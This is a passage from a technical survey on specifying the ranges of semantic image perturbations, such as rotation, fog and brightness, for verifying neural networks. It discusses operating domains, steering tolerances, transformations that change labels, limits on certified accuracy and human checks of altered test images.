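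Two nearby recordings that each contribute 0.6 give a total of 0.84. The combination counts as part of the ODD if its total reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold using held-back recordings and the share of valid conditions that the user allows it to wrongly exclude, such as 10%. If there are examples of forbidden conditions, the method shrinks the bells near them until each example scores below a set limit.

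A simpler approach is to take the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every recording. But the hull often includes combinations that never occur. For the LARD limits, it would allow about 20 degrees of roll at 2,500 metres, where the table allows 15. Christensen and colleagues compared the two approaches on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, after marking one region of conditions as forbidden. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region, while their method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was also given forbidden examples.

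The hull's extra combinations matter mainly when a proof fails, as do the tilts that a scanner never produces. Conditions missing from the region are worse, because a successful proof does not cover them.

The method of Christensen and colleagues recognised only 59% and 46% of the test conditions that belonged to the known ODD on two versions of the collision-avoidance task. The threshold was set for 10% wrongful exclusions, but that target applies only to future conditions that resemble the recorded ones, and they explain that the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD. Similarly, if all recorded landings took place in calm weather, the target would not apply to the larger roll angles that occur in gusts.

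Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds where the data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If pilots sometimes flew unsafe approaches, those approaches remain in the ODD unless somebody labels them as forbidden. They have not tested the method when conditions change between development and use, or when some labels are wrong. They recommend it as a supplement to expert judgement.

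Most verifiers accept an interval or a rectangle of parameter values, while this method produces an irregular region. To use the result in a proof, an engineer could cover the region with small rectangles and verify each one, but the number of rectangles grows quickly with the number of parameters.

### A steering tolerance from the width of a lane

Fog, darkness and a low sun change a picture in complicated ways, and Ghalan and colleagues found a way to describe each with a single number. They studied small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. Their simulator, CARLA, can render the same view from exactly the same camera position in clear weather and in fog. They then blended the two images:

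x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog - x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

A pixel that is 0.2 in the clear image and 0.7 in fog becomes 0.45 at s = 0.5. At s = 1, the image shows the simulator's full fog. The night and low-sun ranges were built in the same way.

They first tried Koschmieder's law, which has the advantage of a physical parameter. It matched the simulator's fog images fairly well, with an R² of 0.848 over the road area, where 1 is a perfect match. But the network reacted far more strongly to the calculated fog than to the rendered fog, so they rejected the model. A good pixel match is evidently not enough to show that a range represents a condition for a particular network. They also rejected a set of real photographs taken in good and bad weather, because the paired pictures came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint. They left out rain because CARLA adds random changes over time,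 which two fixed images cannot represent.

To decide how much steering error is acceptable, they started from the lane. It is 3.500 metres wide and the car, including mirrors, is 2.164 metres wide, so a centred car can drift by

(3.500 - 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres

before part of it leaves the lane. A constant steering error gradually turns the car, and the turned car moves sideways. After T seconds, an error of Δ radians has moved it by about v²T²Δ/(2L), where v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. Setting this equal to the 0.668 metres gives the largest error the car can absorb. The network expresses steering as a fraction of a maximum angle of 70 degrees, or 1.222 radians, so the tolerance is

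2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.9408² × 1.85² × 1.222) = 0.0120.

That is about 0.84 degrees of steering. The car travels at 8.9408 metres per second (20 miles per hour), its axles are 3.005 metres apart, and T is 1.85 seconds. The speed and axle spacing are known, but Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the steering errors at which the car began to leave its lane on a simulated highway. They then used the same value on a second road, an urban arterial with tighter corners.

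The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. At 60 miles per hour, a more usual highway speed, the same formula would give about 0.0013. A range that passes this test at 20 miles per hour may fail it badly at 60 in the same fog.

For each road, they trained one network on clear weather only and another on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The verifier bounded how far each condition could move the steering from the same network's output on the clear image, averaged over positions along the road. Clear-weather cases pass automatically. In the other 12 cases, the verdicts agreed with simulated driving in 10: all six on the highway and four of six on the arterial.

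### The fog between clear and full

On the arterial road, the clear-trained network passed in full fog and full low sun but exceeded the steering tolerance at intermediate strengths of each. Its average steering error in full fog was 0.69 of the tolerance, but at the worst fog strength, 0.41, the error reached 1.01 times the tolerance. The difference was larger with low sun, where the error was 0.37 of the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times the tolerance at a strength of 0.60. A check at only the two ends of the range would have passed both conditions. On the highway, the worst single strength was always the full one.

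This is good evidence that an engineer should not assume the strongest disturbance is the hardest, but weaker evidence about what happens on the road. The car left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the intermediate strengths. However, they drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within tolerance, so the criterion seems to have been wrong about the only strength they drove. They leave driving at the intermediate strengths to future work.

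One possible reason is that the formula allows the disturbance to use up the whole 0.668 metres. In clear weather, this network already drifted by as much as 0.42 metres. Fog at 0.69 of the tolerance would add about 0.46 metres, for a total of 0.88. For low sun, the same sum gives 0.66 metres, just under the limit. This is only a rough check, because the worst errors need not occur in the same place, but subtracting the clear-weather drift from the tolerance would be safer. Averaging over the whole road could also hide a large error in one bend.

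The fog result at 0.41 is also sensitive to the fitted T. With T at 1.5 seconds, close to the human reaction time that Ghalan and colleagues cite to support their value, the worst error at any single fog strength would fall from 1.01 to 0.66 of the tolerance. They report that the highway verdicts stay the same under changes of this size, but the arterial road verdict, with its margin of 1%, clearly would not.

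The two disagreements between proof and driving come from step 5. The network trained on all four conditions drove the arterial road successfully in fog and at night, and no single strength pushed its average error over the tolerance. But the specification let the strength vary independently at each of 133 positions. The worst case could therefore combine thick fog at one position with clear air at the next, using whichever strength pushed the steering in the same direction each time, and this raised the errors to 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance. The positions are only about 14 metres apart at the car's speed. Real fog can be patchy, but it is unlikely to vary in exactly the pattern that produces a particular network's largest error. Limiting how fast the strength may change between neighbouring positions would remove most of these combinations.

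A blend also probably doesn't look like thinner fog. Suppose that in full fog a nearby sign keeps 90% of its contrast and a distant one keeps 10%. A half-and-half blend gives 95% and 55%. Under Koschmieder's law, fog of half the density gives 95% and 32%, so the distant sign is much too clear in the blend. The network had already responded differently to two versions of fog that matched fairly well, so it could also respond differently to a blend and to thinner fog. CARLA can render fog at intermediate densities, so this would be easy to test by comparing the network's steering on those images and on the blends.

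Even a perfect blend would represent the simulator's fog, and Ghalan and colleagues do not say how far a driver could see in it. Without that distance, an engineer cannot convert a strength of 0.41 into metres of visibility or decide whether full strength is thick enough for a particular road. The lane width does not help, because it limits only the steering error. To set the upper end of the fog range, an engineer would need visibility records from the road, a rule for when the car must stop driving, and images rendered at the lowest visibility the rule allows.

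## When a transformation changes the correct answer

A range that matches the operating conditions can still contain images for which the original answer is wrong. For example, a given road may well have fog that hides the lane markings completely. A range based on visibility records would then include that fog, but nobody could determine a steering angle from a plain grey image. Whoever sets the range has to work out the correct answer at every point in it, which depends on the task at least as much as on the transformation.

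### Three outcomes

A transformation can make a different label correct. Rotating a printed 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, and mirroring a b turns it into a d. *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (Coulombe, 2018) gives both as examples of changes to avoid when creating extra training images for character recognition, because the new images would have the wrong labels.

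Some transformations leave an image with no correct label. MNIST digits have a margin of about four pixels on each side, so a shift of 2 or 3 pixels cuts off little or none of the digit. A shift of 14 pixels pushes half the digit out of the frame. An 8 pushed to the left looks like a 3, and one pushed up looks like a 0. Shifting the digit a few more pixels leaves only a stray mark that isn't a digit.

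When a transformation darkens a picture of a stop sign until it is completely black, "stop sign" is still correct if the label describes the object, but not if it describes what the picture shows. Labels that describe what the picture shows suit verification better, because the network receives only the picture, and completely black pictures are identical whatever object was photographed. If the system has a "cannot see" output, that may be the correct answer.

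In the remaining case the answer changes in a known way, and the task is equivariant. Mirroring a picture of a road turns a left bend into a right bend, so the steering angle should change sign. The property becomes

for every c in C, f(T(x; c)) = S(y; c),

where S says how the correct answer y changes with the parameter c. For steering, S reverses the sign under mirroring, and in practice the equality would need a tolerance.

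The same transformation can need a different rule S in different tasks. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two robot-arm tasks. In one, the robot stacks a triangle on a cube, and mirroring the scene also mirrors the correct movement. In the other, it pushes a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The red cube still belongs on the left when the scene is mirrored, so a mirrored movement would be wrong. Similarly, in steering, mirroring the scene moves a car from the right-hand lane to the left-hand one, and reversing the steering angle is correct only if the car's task is to stay in whatever lane it is in.

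Wang and colleagues also sort digits into three groups by what a half turn does to them. A 0 keeps its label, a 6 gets a different one, and a 4 becomes a shape that does not occur in the data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) treats the true answer as undefined for anything outside the data. This assumption is convenient for theory but too strong for choosing a range. An upside-down car is still a car, even though photographs rarely show one. Conversely, a failing camera may send black frames in actual use, and those have no correct label.

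### Cases beyond digits

| Task | Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name a handwritten digit | Mirror top to bottom | Some 2s and 5s swap |
| Name a handwritten mathematical symbol | Turn by 45° | A right arrow becomes a diagonal arrow |
| Name a handwritten mathematical symbol | Stretch or enlarge | π can come to look like Π |
| Read an arrow on a road sign | Quarter turn | "Straight ahead" becomes "turn right" |
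| Say which lung has collapsed on an X-ray | Mirror left to right | Left and right swap |
| Say whether any lung has collapsed | Mirror left to right | Unchanged |
| Name the colour of a single traffic lamp | Hue shift of 120° | Red becomes green |
| Name a cell type on a microscope slide | Any rotation | Unchanged |
| Tell a spiral galaxy from an elliptical one | Any rotation or mirroring | Unchanged |
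| Say which way a spiral galaxy winds | Mirror left to right | Reversed |

Rotating a picture of a slide or a galaxy does not change the correct answer, because these pictures have no natural upright position. A technician can put a slide under the microscope either way round, and there is no "up" in space. But this holds only for questions that do not involve direction. The two X-ray rows use the same picture and transformation, but only one of the answers changes.

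The traffic lamp example is simple only in a close crop. In a picture of the whole signal, a hue shift from red to green puts a green lamp at the top, where the red one should be. The lamp's colour then conflicts with its position, and it is unclear whether either label is correct.

### When two ranges overlap

Suppose image B is image A turned by φ degrees about the centre, with φ between 0 and 180, and the two have different true labels. Both get the range ±θ. Measured from A's position, rotations of A cover the angles from -θ to θ, and rotations of B cover those from φ - θ to φ + θ. The intervals meet when

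φ - θ ≤ θ, or θ ≥ φ/2.

At θ = φ/2, turning A halfway towards B gives the same image as turning B halfway towards A. A and B are therefore a conflicting pair for all θ ≥ φ/2.

If a 9 is exactly a 6 rotated by 180 degrees, their labels conflict once the rotation range reaches ±90 degrees, because both can then become the same digit lying on its side. At ±30 degrees, their ranges are still 120 degrees apart, so the familiar 6 and 9 example is not an argument against the conventional 30-degree range. Two differently labelled images 60 degrees apart would be an argument against it, because rotating each by 30 degrees could produce the same image.

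Arrows can be separated by smaller angles than that. In *On-line Recognition of Handwritten Mathematical Symbols*, Thoma (2014) built a recogniser for 369 symbols and considered adding rotated copies to the training data. He proposed keeping the rotation strictly between -22.5 and +22.5 degrees because some arrows are already 45-degree rotations of each other. This is the φ/2 rule, applied to training instead of verification. Road signs can be equally close. In much of Europe, a horizontal arrow on a round blue sign means "turn right", and an arrow slanting down at about 45 degrees means "keep right". If the two arrows had exactly the same shape, their rotation ranges would meet at about ±22.5 degrees.

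The ranges can differ. If A may turn up to a degrees towards B, and B up to b degrees towards A, they meet when a + b reaches φ. This version applies when each picture has its own range, as with the runway images taken at different rolls.

The same reasoning works for any transformation whose steps add, such as a hue shift. If a red lamp is at 0 degrees on the colour wheel and an amber one is at about 40, otherwise identical pictures of them conflict at hue shifts of ±20 degrees. Scale factors multiply, so the halfway point between two sizes is the square root of their ratio. A symbol and a copy of it 1.5 times as large conflict once the range runs from about 0.82 to 1.22. Mirroring has no halfway point, so b and d conflict as soon as the specification allows mirroring. Some pairs conflict even without a perturbation. Thoma's users wrote in an empty box without a baseline, so nothing distinguished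 a small o from a capital O.

The conflict between 6 and 9 at ±90 degrees is exact because a quarter turn of a square image only moves pixels to new places. Other rotations usually blend pixels, and two in a row blend them twice. If image B is image A turned by 60 degrees, then turning A by 30 degrees gives an image that has been blended once, while turning B back by 30 degrees gives one that has been blended twice. A network could in principle tell the two results apart by the blur. Nobody would want a classifier that did, and allowing a small amount of pixel noise on top of the rotation would restore the conflict.

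### Labels that fail before any pair conflicts

A range smaller than half of φ can still include turns that change the correct label. When a pair conflicts, at most one of the two labels is correct for the shared image, so the correct label has already changed for at least one member of the pair, and it may have changed at a much smaller turn. Suppose A and B are 60 degrees apart and the correct answer changes 20 degrees from A. Ranges of ±25 degrees don't conflict, but the specification requires the wrong answer for A at turns between 20 and 25 degrees.

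A search for conflicting pairs also misses pictures that lose their correct label without matching a differently labelled picture in the dataset. If the dataset contains 6s but no 9s, the search won't flag a 6 that has been rotated into a 9. A badly written 6 might also become unreadable at 70 degrees without resembling anything else, and only experiments with readers can show where that happens. At a contrast factor of 0.01, every picture looks black to a person, but the pixel values still differ, so the search finds no conflicts until the factor reaches zero and all the pictures become identical. Finding no conflicts is therefore weak evidence that a range preserves labels, although a single conflict proves that it doesn't.

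### The cap on certified accuracy

No classifier can be certified correct on both members of a conflicting pair, since it would have to give the shared image two labels. If a test set of n images contains m conflicting pairs, and no test image belongs to more than one of them, certified accuracy is at most 1 - m/n. Ten such pairs among 100 images limit it to 90%, however good the network and the verifier are. Overlapping pairs can't each be counted, because if one 6 conflicts with five 9s, a classifier could still be certified correct on all five 9s and fail only on the 6.

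Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, calculate the cap on accuracy for any pattern of overlaps. They treat each image as a point and link differently labelled images whose allowed sets share a member. Within a linked group, the probabilities of answering correctly throughout each set can add up to at most 1. Maximising their average over all images under these limits gives the best accuracy any classifier could reach. The method works for allowed sets defined by rotation ranges as well as pixel-distance balls. The best classifier may randomise its answers, whereas an ordinary network gives a fixed answer to each input, so it either classifies an image correctly throughout its allowed set or fails somewhere in it. The cap for an ordinary network is therefore the size of the largest set of images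 with no links between them, as a share of all images.

The maximum certifiable share of inputs can fall quickly as the rotation range widens. For example, a dataset might contain eight arrows of the same shape, pointing in directions 45 degrees apart, each with its own label. Ranges below ±22.5 degrees cause no conflict. From ±22.5 degrees, each arrow conflicts with its two neighbours, so a network can be certified on at most every other arrow, or 50%. The limit falls to two arrows (25%) from ±45 degrees and one arrow (12.5%) from ±90 degrees.

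Real pairs are rarely exact, so a network can score somewhat above the cap. Wang and colleagues tested a network built to give the same answer for all eight orientations of a square image (four quarter turns and their mirror images). If a printed 6 and 9 are exact rotations of each other, the network cannot tell them apart. It should therefore misclassify half of those two digits, or 10% of the total, which limits its accuracy to 90%. It scored 92.5% overall, with 63% on 6s and 76% on 9s, where an ordinary network scored about 95% and 96%. Wang and colleagues suggest that in some fonts a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6. On handwritten digits the loss of accuracy was smaller, with 94% of 6s correct, though accuracy on 2s fell from 98.6% to 91.8% because an upside-down mirror image of a 2 can look like a 5.

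Classes can also overlap without any identifiable pairs. Some images are ambiguous even before they are transformed, such as a cat-like picture that is really the back of a dog. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) show that spreading each image over its allowed set increases the overlap between classes, so the cap on certified accuracy falls as the sets grow. For small pixel changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, they calculate a cap of 67.49%, while the best certified result in 2023 was 62.84%. If the cap is right, most of the remaining failures were unavoidable. But it is an estimate, because nobody knows the true overlap between the classes, and it does not carry over to rotation. Still, a low certified accuracy may result from the range chosen in the specification rather than from a weakness in the model.

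### Rival definitions of robustness

Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and researchers disagree about whether a network that then labels it a 9 has made an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) separates three definitions that others had often used under the same name. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives two of them other names, in which "the ball" means the set of allowed images.

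| Name | The answer on the altered image is an error if it differs from |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | the network's own answer on the original |
| Corrupted instance, or constant in the ball | the true label of the original |
| Error region, or exact in the ball | the true label of the altered image |

Pei and colleagues' self-comparison property uses the prediction-change definition, and certified accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition. All three definitions agree if the network classifies the original input correctly and the true label stays the same throughout the set. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity", which is equivalent to the range being label-preserving.

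Outside such a range, the definitions can give opposite results. If the range for rotating a 6 covers every angle, a perfect network changes its answer to 9 at 180 degrees, so it fails the first two definitions and passes the error-region one. A network that answers 6 at every angle passes the first two and fails the error-region one. Wang and colleagues' network passed the prediction-change test on every image for its eight transformations but got more than a third of printed 6s wrong.

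In an example from Diochnos and colleagues, the inputs are strings of random bits, and the correct answer is "yes" only if ten particular bits are all 1. Under the prediction-change definition, a perfect classifier's robustness is the average number of bits someone must flip to change its answer, which is 10/2 + 1/2¹⁰, or about 5. Under the error-region definition, its robustness is infinite because no flip can make it wrong. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the correct answer is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes that answer, so even a classifier that always gives the correct answer has an error rate of 100% under the constant-in-the-ball definition.

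*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives an extreme case, in which the perturbation set includes every possible input. The best classifier under the constant-in-the-ball definition then gives every input the same label, while the best classifier under the exact-in-the-ball definition is the true labelling.

Even so, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) reports that the constant version is more widely used. It is more practical because it needs only one label per image, which the dataset already has. The exact version needs the true label of every altered image, and nobody can label all the images in a continuous rotation range one by one. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition but separate what robustness means from how people estimate it. That separation seems right for verification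 too, where the fixed label is only a stand-in for the true one.

The distinction matters because networks do ignore changes that alter the correct answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can run backwards. They combined the internal values that determine the answer for one image with all the other values from a second image, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities over 1,000 categories as the first. An attack on a standard network produced similar failures. If a specification's range is wide enough to include changes that alter the correct answer, a proof over that range would certify this failure as robustness, and training for it would encourage the failure.

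(Their vocabulary is a trap for readers of the verification literature. Jacobsen and colleagues call a perturbation "semantic" if it changes the true label and "nuisance" if it does not. A semantic perturbation specification, in the sense used by verifiers, is meant to contain only what they call nuisance.)

### When the label survives but learning suffers

A transformation can still make learning harder even when it preserves the true label. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, study how many training examples a learner needs when it knows that certain transformations preserve labels. They assume throughout that labels are preserved, which excludes data in which a 6 can turn into a 9. The cases they consider differ in whether any classifier available to the learner is correct on both the natural and the transformed images.

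The VC dimension measures how difficult learning is. It is the largest number of images that the available classifiers can label in every possible combination. The number of examples needed is roughly this dimension divided by the error rate the user will accept. Two versions of the dimension account for transformations and can be smaller. The version "across orbits" counts only images that are not transformed copies of one another. The version "of orbits" also requires each labelling to come from a classifier that gives all copies of an image the same label. With 1,000 upright images, 12 evenly spaced rotations of each and a very flexible set of classifiers, the ordinary dimension is 12,000 and both smaller versions are 1,000.

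Data augmentation helps if some available classifier is right on all natural images and all their transformed copies. The number of training examples augmentation needs then depends on the across-orbits dimension instead of the ordinary one. It is still not the best method, because it applies the transformations only to the training images. If a learner also considers the transformed copies of each new image it classifies, the number of training examples it needs depends on the of-orbits dimension, which can be far smaller.

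Augmentation can do harm when the best available classifier is right on natural images but wrong on some transformed copies that never occur naturally. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with land birds photographed on land and water birds photographed on water. The transformation swaps the background but leaves the bird unchanged. Suppose the learner can choose only between two classifiers, one that labels birds on water as water birds and birds on land as land birds, and one that does the reverse. A single original photograph is enough to choose correctly. After augmentation, every bird appears on both backgrounds, so each classifier is right half the time and the learner cannot choose between them. To learn efficiently in this setting, the learner has to know which images are originals. The same is true when no available classifier is right on all the natural images.

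The example is artificial, since a modern network can learn the shape of a bird, and an engineer may not want a classifier that looks only at the background. But Wang and colleagues found a related problem in an experiment. They shaded the left and right sides of the robot's sorting area different greys, so that a mirrored scene never matched a real one and no two scenes conflicted. A network forced to mirror its actions succeeded 71.5% of the time, while an ordinary network succeeded 99.5% of the time. Making a system handle images that will not occur can therefore reduce its accuracy on those that will. This is a reason to keep a range close to the operating conditions even where the transformation doesn't change the label.

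These results carry over only partly to the usual ranges. Most of the theory concerns transformations that form a group, meaning that applying any two in a row gives another transformation in the set and each can be undone by one in the set. All rotations form a group, but rotations of up to 30 degrees do not, because two of them can add up to 60. Some of the limits Shao and colleagues prove hold without this condition, but they leave open how well augmentation works in general without it, and what it means to preserve an uncertain label. If a blurred picture is equally likely to be a car or a tree, it is not obvious that the chances are still equal after a rotation.

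## Finding and repairing label changes inside a proposed range

An engineer can check a proposed range for label changes in three steps: search the data for conflicting pairs, ask people to label transformed images from near the ends of the range, and compare their answers class by class. The search comes first because it needs little human time and may rule out the range on its own, but the engineer still needs people's labels if it finds no conflicts. An engineer who finds label changes has to narrow the range, change the answer the specification requires, or exclude some inputs.

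### Searching for conflicting pairs

For rotation, the search only has to turn one image of each pair, by up to twice the limit. For a range of ±30 degrees, the program turns one image through every angle from -60 to +60 degrees and compares each result with the other, unrotated image. Ten thousand digits in ten equal classes form about 45 million differently labelled pairs. In one-degree steps, that is about 5.4 billion comparisons, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes.

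Blending makes exact matches rare, so the program should list the closest pairs for someone to inspect. To set a threshold for closeness, the engineer can rotate a picture by 30 degrees and back, then measure its pixel distance from the original, which comes from blending alone. Any differently labelled pair closer than that is a conflict for practical purposes.

### Small changes that alter the label

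*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar search to find small pixel changes that alter the label people give to a digit. For an 8 from MNIST, the program goes through the training digits with other labels and tries rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears of up to 20% and size changes of up to 50%. It keeps the version closest to the 8, which in the paper's illustration is a 3.

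The program then makes the 8 more like this 3. One version tries to change as few pixels as possible. It marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness scale, groups them into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. A generative network scores how much each result looks like a real digit, which helps discard unnecessary changes. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. The other version can change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blends the original towards its target within that limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

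Forty people each labelled 100 digit images, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of an image's raters agreed on the same new label.

| Allowed change | Made by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | Program | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
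| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The 55% is doubtful because the counts Tramèr and colleagues report for 100 images add up to 107: 55 with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without a consensus. An earlier version, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives 48, 34 and 18 in its text but 55% in its table. The 48 probably follows the 70% rule, and the 55 may count every image whose most common answer was new. The 34 matters more for setting a range, because the original label no longer had 70% support on the other 66 images.

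The researchers also tested a classifier with a proof of at least 87% accuracy for pixel changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 images the program made within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people now read differently.

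Training for robustness made this problem worse. On images whose label had changed within the 0.4 limit, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time, while a network that kept 60% accuracy under a standard attack of the same size gave it only 8%. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

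These limits are all pixel distances, so we can infer little from the percentages about rotation or brightness. A limit of 0.4 lets 784 pixels change independently, while a rotation range has one parameter and covers far fewer images. The lesson about proofs still applies to ranges of any kind.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that finding a distance measure that always places images with the same label as x nearer to x than images with other labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure, someone could store one example of each class, give every new image the label of the nearest example, and never make a mistake. The result also applies to semantic perturbations because it holds for any measure of how much an image has changed, so no general formula can replace checking the labels.

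Jacobsen and colleagues add that some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, which makes it hard to set one limit for a whole dataset. They also describe a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, so it ignores most pixel changes smaller than 0.5 and looks very robust. But this step may make a 1 and a 4 identical even when people can easily tell them apart. A search for conflicting pairs should therefore compare images after the system's preprocessing.

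Tramèr and colleagues assumed that their rotations, shifts, shears and size changes preserved labels. They had people check this and dropped the images whose labels had changed. They do not say how many images they dropped, so their check is only weak evidence that rotating a digit by 20 degrees preserves its label.

### Asking people about the ends of the range

To relabel images, the engineer draws some at random, transforms them to the ends of the range and mixes them with unaltered ones. The raters should not see the original labels, and they need a "cannot tell" option. The unaltered images show how reliable the raters are. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, all the raters agreed on the labels of 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness cannot explain much of the disagreement about altered ones.

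Samples from near the ends of the range are the most informative, because people who can read a digit at 30 degrees can almost certainly read it at 15, whereas a network's errors may be scattered across the range. If the engineer drew angles evenly from ±30 degrees, only one sample in 30 would fall within a degree of either end. With several parameters, the ends become corners, and four parameters give 16 of them. Some samples should also come from the interior, because the corners may not be the hardest settings. A brightness shift, for example, can make a low-contrast picture easier or harder to read.

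Suppose people find no label changes in 300 randomly drawn samples. If the true rate of label changes were p, the chance of this result would be (1 - p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The engineer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. When none of n samples changes label, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so it is about 10% for 30 samples and 0.1% for 3,000. The limit applies only to images and parameter values like those sampled. A rate of 1% would still mean 100 label changes among 10,000 images. Testing both ends of the range on 300 images produces 600 transformed images but still counts as 300 samples, because two versions of the same digit are not independent.

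A single label change raises the limit noticeably. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that uses generative models to alter test images. Human raters checked 300 of its images and found one that no longer matched its original label. The observed rate is 0.3%, but the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.6%.

Using more raters makes each image's label more reliable, but it doesn't replace checking more images. A rater who misreads 2% of clear digits would report about six false label changes in 300 of them. Requiring two raters to agree on the same new label would remove nearly all of these errors, but it would also discard many ambiguous images that the check should find. If half of all people read an image as a 4 and half as a 9, two raters will disagree about it half the time. It is safer to count a disagreement as a failure to preserve the label.

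Two raters, or even seven, are too few to settle the label of a single image. Tramèr and colleagues collected about 2,000 labels for at least 300 altered images, so the average image had fewer than seven raters. If 60% of people would give an image its original label, the image should fail a rule that requires 70% agreement. But with seven raters, there is a 42% chance that at least five choose the original label and the image passes. Such errors matter less when the aim is to estimate a rate over hundreds of images.

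*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports the share of images that people mark "Unsure" separately from the share that keep their label. An engineer should do the same, because an unreadable 6 and a 6 that everyone reads as a 9 need different repairs.

### Comparing the classes

A low overall rate of label changes can hide a high rate in one class. If 300 samples are spread evenly over ten digits, each digit gets 30, and finding no label changes among 30 samples is consistent with a rate of up to about 10%. If 5% of 6s change label and no other digit does, a sample of 30 sixes would miss this 21% of the time, while a sample of 300 would almost never miss it. Supporting a 1% limit for every digit would take 300 samples per digit, or 3,000 in total. If that is too many, the engineer can take extra samples only from the classes with the closest pairs in the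 search.

The driving images in *DILLEMA* show how a high combined rate can hide a lower rate for one category. Among the questions on which raters reached a consensus, they found that the road was preserved in 92 of 93 cases, vehicles in all 24 and pedestrians in 11 of 13. The combined rate is 98%, but the rate for pedestrians is 85%. With only 13 cases, the true failure rate for pedestrians could be from about 2% to 45%.

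### How often generated tests change the label

Label changes can be common when nobody checks for them. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied five tools that alter images until a network gives the wrong answer. They recruited 220 people online and had two of them label each image. The table shows the share of recognisable images that kept their original label.

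| Tool | What it alters | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness, or patches of the image | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixel noise | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | The input to a generative network | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative network | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 93% | 9% | Not tested |

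These rates probably overstate the problem for a random sample from a range, because the tools keep only images that the network gets wrong. DeepXplore comes closest to a semantic range, since one of its effects brightens or darkens the whole picture, but its results combine this effect with the patches. All the tests started from a single class in each dataset, a 5 or a pizza, so they cannot show how the rates differ between classes. The 100% for photographs comes from only 20 images, so the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

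Discarding disagreements also makes some of the figures look better than they are. For DeepXplore's house numbers, the two raters agreed on whether an image showed a house number for 68% of the images. Of 100 generated images, both raters recognised a number in 52, and only about 41 of those kept their label.

Riccio and Tonella also tested programs meant to replace human raters. These programs learn to reconstruct the training images, then reject any new image that they reconstruct poorly. Their results matched human judgements of whether an image was recognisable 78% of the time, but a recognisable image may not have kept its label. A 6 that has turned into a well-formed 9 would pass this kind of check. One program accepted every digit that Sinvad produced, although only 58% had kept their labels.

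Such programs may still save raters some time by removing obviously ruined images. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines a limited number of human judgements with 13 measures that compare each altered image with its original. Both pixel-by-pixel measures and measures of higher-level features helped predict the human judgements.

Labels assigned by an algorithm can be just as unreliable. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, had ten people relabel 500 digits made with the method of Tramèr and colleagues. Training an ordinary network on the images with the algorithm's labels cut its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. With the labels people chose, accuracy fell only to 95%. The drop to 7.9% seems too large for 500 partly mislabelled images to cause alone, so something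 else may have gone wrong in the training, but the experiment still gives no reason to trust the algorithm's labels.

### Narrowing the range for everyone

Suppose a system reads single digits from pages that may arrive any way up, so the operating conditions call for every rotation. A 6 then conflicts with a 9. The repairs lead to different requirements:

| Repair | 6 turned by 5° | 6 turned by 180° | 0 turned by 180° |
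|---|---|---|---|
| ±60° for every digit | 6 | No requirement | No requirement |
| A range for each class | 6 | No requirement | 0 |
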